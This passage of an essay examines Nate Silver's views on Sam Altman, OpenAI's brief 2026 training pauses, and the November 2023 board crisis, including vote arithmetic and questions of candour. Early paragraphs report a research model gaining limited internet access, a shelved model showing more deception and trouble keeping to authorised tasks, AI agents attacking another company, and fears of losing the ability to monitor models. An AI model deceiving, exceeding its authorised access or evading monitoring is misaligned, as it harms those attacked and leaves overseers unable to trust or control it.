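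In 2022 Altman told Silver that OpenAI was not pursuing self-improving AI, which is what "recursive" refers to. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both intended to hand as much of their research as possible to their models. People would mostly read the results of experiments that AIs had run. Piper points out that this leaves less and less room for human oversight, at a time when AI agents had just attacked another company, Hugging Face.

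Some leaders at AI companies share Silver's worry. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace (Foster, 2026, *AI leaders call for a slowdown*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, was not keeping up with what the models could do. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly roundup of AI news, adds that he thought people were quickly losing the ability to monitor the models.

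Silver's view has changed less than his language. Someone can think it selfish to block AI for decades and also think that the labs should slow down now. In 2024, though, he expected plateaus in AI progress, which would have given people time to work out how to control AI. Without those plateaus, people have to slow development deliberately to get that time.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that *The Wall Street Journal* had described more deception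 and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI would probably have released the model if it cared only about winning.

But the delays were short. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by 19 November, when Mowshowitz (2026) ranked it in *AI #195* as level with Anthropic's best public model on one index of ability and slightly behind on another. OpenAI had also reportedly dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether a model had become too dangerous. Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, point out that the news came just after OpenAI said it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating on its own scale. Both write for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but they take the news about the team from the *Financial Times*. A delay of a few weeks is a far smaller sacrifice than the one OpenAI promised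 in its 2018 charter, which was to drop out of the race altogether if a careful rival got close enough.

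## The November 2023 board crisis and Altman's return

In November 2023, OpenAI's six board members were responsible for holding the organization to its charter. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked there. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call. They gave Microsoft one minute's warning. In their announcement, which a reader copied into the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, they wrote that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no examples.

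The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company over the weekend, until the board gave the job to Emmett Shear, the entrepreneur who suggested citizens' juries. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman jobs. On Monday Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that the two men "now work for Microsoft", though they never started. At least 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees vowed to leave too, according to RealClearBooks' *OpenAI, the Complete Story* (2023). Sutskever signed their letter three days after he had helped to dismiss Altman.

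By Wednesday Altman was back as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired a new board whose other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay from the previous board. Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024.

### Three explanations

Many of Altman's supporters saw a coup by effective altruists who wanted to slow AI down. RealClearBooks blamed "decel cult members" for hijacking the nonprofit ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow AI). A good deal of evidence supported this view. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, and McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. Sutskever feared that AI could destroy humanity. In October Toner had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic's caution and blamed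 ChatGPT for speeding up the race. The journalist Kara Swisher's sources, quoted in Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, described a clash between Altman, who was pushing for profit and speed, and the nonprofit side, which was concerned about safety. After dismissing Altman, the board approached Amodei about running OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic.

The two directors with links to effective altruism had only two of the four votes needed to remove Altman. Shear said he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job, and that it had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety". That wording doesn't rule out a more general disagreement about safety. "Coup" is also an odd word for the removal, since OpenAI's rules gave the directors that power.

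In 2024, Silver told 80,000 Hours that people had "maybe somewhat incorrectly" called the crisis an EA coup. He thought the reporting pointed to more banal causes, internal struggles and a lack of transparency, much as the board had said. This explains why D'Angelo, who had no particular tie to effective altruism, voted with the others. It is less clear why the board acted so suddenly, since a board that distrusts its chief executive can usually investigate first and arrange a successor.

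The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen attributed the timing of the crisis to the split of votes on the board, in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted on the day Altman returned. Three directors had left that year, and the other six could not agree on replacements because any new member would give one side a majority. Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner over her paper, and he began sounding out other directors about replacing her. Branwen considered the paper a pretext, reasoning that with Toner gone and Sutskever on his side, Altman would have had a majority and could have used it to appoint friendly directors and make his control permanent.

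| Situation | With Altman | Against him | What the majority could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six directors, Sutskever backs Altman | 3 | 3 | Nothing, because the vote is tied |
| Toner leaves, Sutskever backs Altman | 3 | 2 | Appoint Altman's allies |
| Six directors, Sutskever opposes Altman | 2 | 4 | Dismiss Altman |
| Altman and Brockman gone, Sutskever changes his mind | 1 | 3 | Keep Altman out |

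Mowshowitz came to much the same view that week, though he also thought Altman sincerely believed that his own control was best for everyone. Critics of this theory asked why the directors could not just refuse to remove Toner, since a tied vote would presumably have failed. Branwen replied that Altman would never have let it come to a vote, because he wanted her to go quietly. A better answer is probably that the outside directors needed Sutskever's support to dismiss Altman and could not count on having it for long.

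### Silent votes

The last row of the table shows that the three outsiders could still have outvoted Sutskever after he changed his mind. They lost because of people who had no seats on the board. Silver told 80,000 Hours that perhaps the "anonymous collective" really runs the AI labs, through the "silent votes" of engineers who build the models and could leave. He discussed the attempt to remove Altman immediately afterwards.

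On paper, the board had enormous power. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* describes how its journalist asked Toner on stage, less than two months earlier, whether she would really stop OpenAI's work if she had to, and she demurred. In practice, a board that meets occasionally can do little to a chief executive except dismiss him, and he can prepare for that by hiring loyal people.

Suppose the directors valued OpenAI under a new chief executive at 100, OpenAI under Altman at 60, and the same engineers working at Microsoft, free of the charter, at 30. If q is the chance that the staff stay, dismissing Altman is worthwhile when

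100q + 30(1 − q) > 60, which gives q > 3/7, or about 43%

These values are made up, but they show how a reasonable bet could become hopeless. The directors had some reason to expect the staff to stay, because senior managers had complained to them about Altman. Once nearly everyone had signed the letter, q might have been 5%, and holding firm would have been worth only 33.5. Taking Altman back was better, even though most of the directors lost their seats.

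Quitting is normally expensive, and one engineer who leaves alone changes very little. Microsoft's offer removed most of the expense, and the letter showed each person that the others would go too. The directors had their own threat, since OpenAI's managers complained that the board had told them that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The threat would have been strong if closing OpenAI had stopped the work, but the engineers could have continued it at Microsoft, with a richer employer and without OpenAI's charter.

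Employees who silently backed Altman may have had reasons other than trust in his judgement about AI. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that money at risk. They also had little information, since the board would not explain why it had fired him. Even Shear struggled to get a full explanation and threatened to resign without one.

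Engineers have also used this power to restrain OpenAI. In its early years, executives discussed a plan to make rival governments bid against each other for its technology. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, an April 2026 commentary on a New Yorker investigation, quotes a former employee who recalls that OpenAI dropped the plan after several people talked about quitting. Brockman denies that the plan was serious. The staff's power can therefore protect the public or a chief executive, depending on what the staff care about at the time.

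But Silver also thinks Altman's own decisions matter more because so few companies are in the race. If one of a thousand bakeries slows down, its customers buy their bread from the others, but if one of three or four leading AI labs slows down, or loses 700 people to Microsoft, all the others have to rethink their plans. The crisis supports both points. The engineers decided who won, but they used that power to demand Altman in particular. Sutskever's vote mattered at least as much, because the board could not have dismissed Altman without it.

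### What came out later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* warned that the inquiry could still threaten Altman's position, but the inquiry cleared the way for him to rejoin the board. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the lawyers had reviewed 30,000 documents and traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. They found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

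This supports Silver's explanation, but OpenAI published only a summary. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation found that the lawyers had given their findings orally and written no report. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had heard the briefings. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in which a person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

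In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. He had also failed to tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which the directors had believed belonged to the company, as TWiT also recounts. Altman said that putting the fund in his name saved paperwork and that he forgot to transfer it. Taylor answered Toner by pointing to the law firm's findings.

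Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, later found a more specific example. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of her account, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. If that is right, the causes were not as banal as Silver thought. Directors have little reason to object to a product they think a safety committee has approved, so a false statement about its approval keeps the board from overseeing safety, which is its purpose.

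Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey traced the dismissal to power struggles. Sutskever's testimony in Musk's lawsuit supports this account. He said under oath in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He also said that Murati had supplied most of his screenshots and that he had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. Those gaps in checking weaken his dossier as proof, but his statement about waiting strongly supports the theory that the timing depended on votes.

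The dossier ran to about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material. Sutskever sent it as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Farrow and Marantz compared his memos with private notes by Amodei, who had left to found Anthropic three years before the crisis. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Altman had supposedly offered the same job to two people. Amodei also noticed that OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft let Microsoft block mergers, which undercut the charter's promise to help a careful rival. By Amodei's account, Altman denied the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

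Farrow and Marantz talked to more than a hundred people. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz says they found no single conclusive piece of evidence, only many small episodes that add up. That makes the evidence hard to judge, since a determined critic could collect seventy pages about many chief executives. Several of the witnesses also run or work for Altman's competitors, and rivals have spread damaging claims about his private life that the reporters found no evidence for. But Amodei and Sutskever were never close, and they reached the same conclusion years apart.

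Someone familiar with Altman's thinking said he accepts that he was "ham-fisted" in trying to remove Toner, but that he did not mean to manipulate the board. According to people on a call after his dismissal, when directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, he said, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he doesn't recall saying this. Farrow found him more willing to discuss the downsides of being a people pleaser, and judged him less Machiavellian than his harshest critics do. In OpenAI's early days, Altman promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would step down if both of them asked. Brockman also defends Altman, calling the promise "purely altruistic", but the board was alarmed to learn later that its chief executive had in effect given two colleagues the power to remove him.

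On the evidence so far, Silver was right to doubt that Altman's firing was an EA coup. The directors had lost trust in Altman, as Silver thought, and the fight over Toner's seat explains why they acted when they did. Safety mattered mainly because it was one of the subjects on which they thought Altman had misled them.

### Candid with whom?

Silver told 80,000 Hours that the crisis was about a lack of transparency, but soon afterwards he said that people in Altman's "tribe of nerds" are mostly "pretty truth seeking". That view is hard to reconcile with Altman losing his job for not being candid.

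One reply is that candour about the dangers of AI is different from candour with a board. A CEO can warn the public that AI might kill everyone and still mislead his directors about what a safety committee approved. The general warning commits him to very little and cannot embarrass him the next day, whereas an honest answer to a director might delay a product. Silver can therefore hold both views without contradicting himself. But Wiblin had argued that Altman's openness makes him safer than Bankman-Fried because it lets other people step in. In 2023 the board was better placed to step in than anyone else, and although it already knew that AI was dangerous, it needed to know about particular products and approvals.

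Altman's public warnings may also be weaker evidence of honesty than Silver supposes. Farrow and Marantz told WNYC Studios that sharing researchers' fears helped Altman recruit them. OpenAI couldn't match Google's pay, but it could offer the chance to work for the good guys, and Sutskever reportedly turned down $6 million a year from Google. Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a chief executive is honest, and expects an honest one to warn about AI 90% of the time and a merely calculating one 30% of the time. A warning would raise that confidence to 75% (0.9 / 1.2). But if warnings help with hiring, a calculating executive might give them 80% of the time, and a warning would raise the reader's confidence only to 53% (0.9 / 1.7).

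Mowshowitz, with some hesitation, gives Altman more credit than this. He thinks Altman was probably candid about the risks for longer than was good for the business, and finds Altman's account of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's. But he also says Altman emphasized the risks when that was useful and downplayed them when it wasn't. By June 2025, Altman was writing cheerfully about a "gentle singularity" while still acknowledging that alignment was unsolved.

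Altman's public promises have a mixed record too. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got 1% to 2%. Marantz told WNYC Studios that in early 2026 Altman publicly backed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, while privately negotiating to take over the contract.

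Altman's jokes make it no easier to know what he means. The day after his dismissal, he posted that if he started talking, the board should sue him for the full value of his shares. Swisher, quoted by Slashdot, pointed out that he had almost none. The joke would have misled anyone who did not already know that.

Farrow also said that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment", meaning that Altman works out what the other person needs and tells them he needs it too. If so, he might well talk a lot about expected value to an interviewer who thinks in those terms, as Silver does. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Silver argued that effective altruists should have been warier of Bankman-Fried, partly because people who had worked with him at his trading firm, Alameda, were unhappy. Altman's former colleagues were already complaining when Silver said this in 2024, and much more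 of what they said has become public since.
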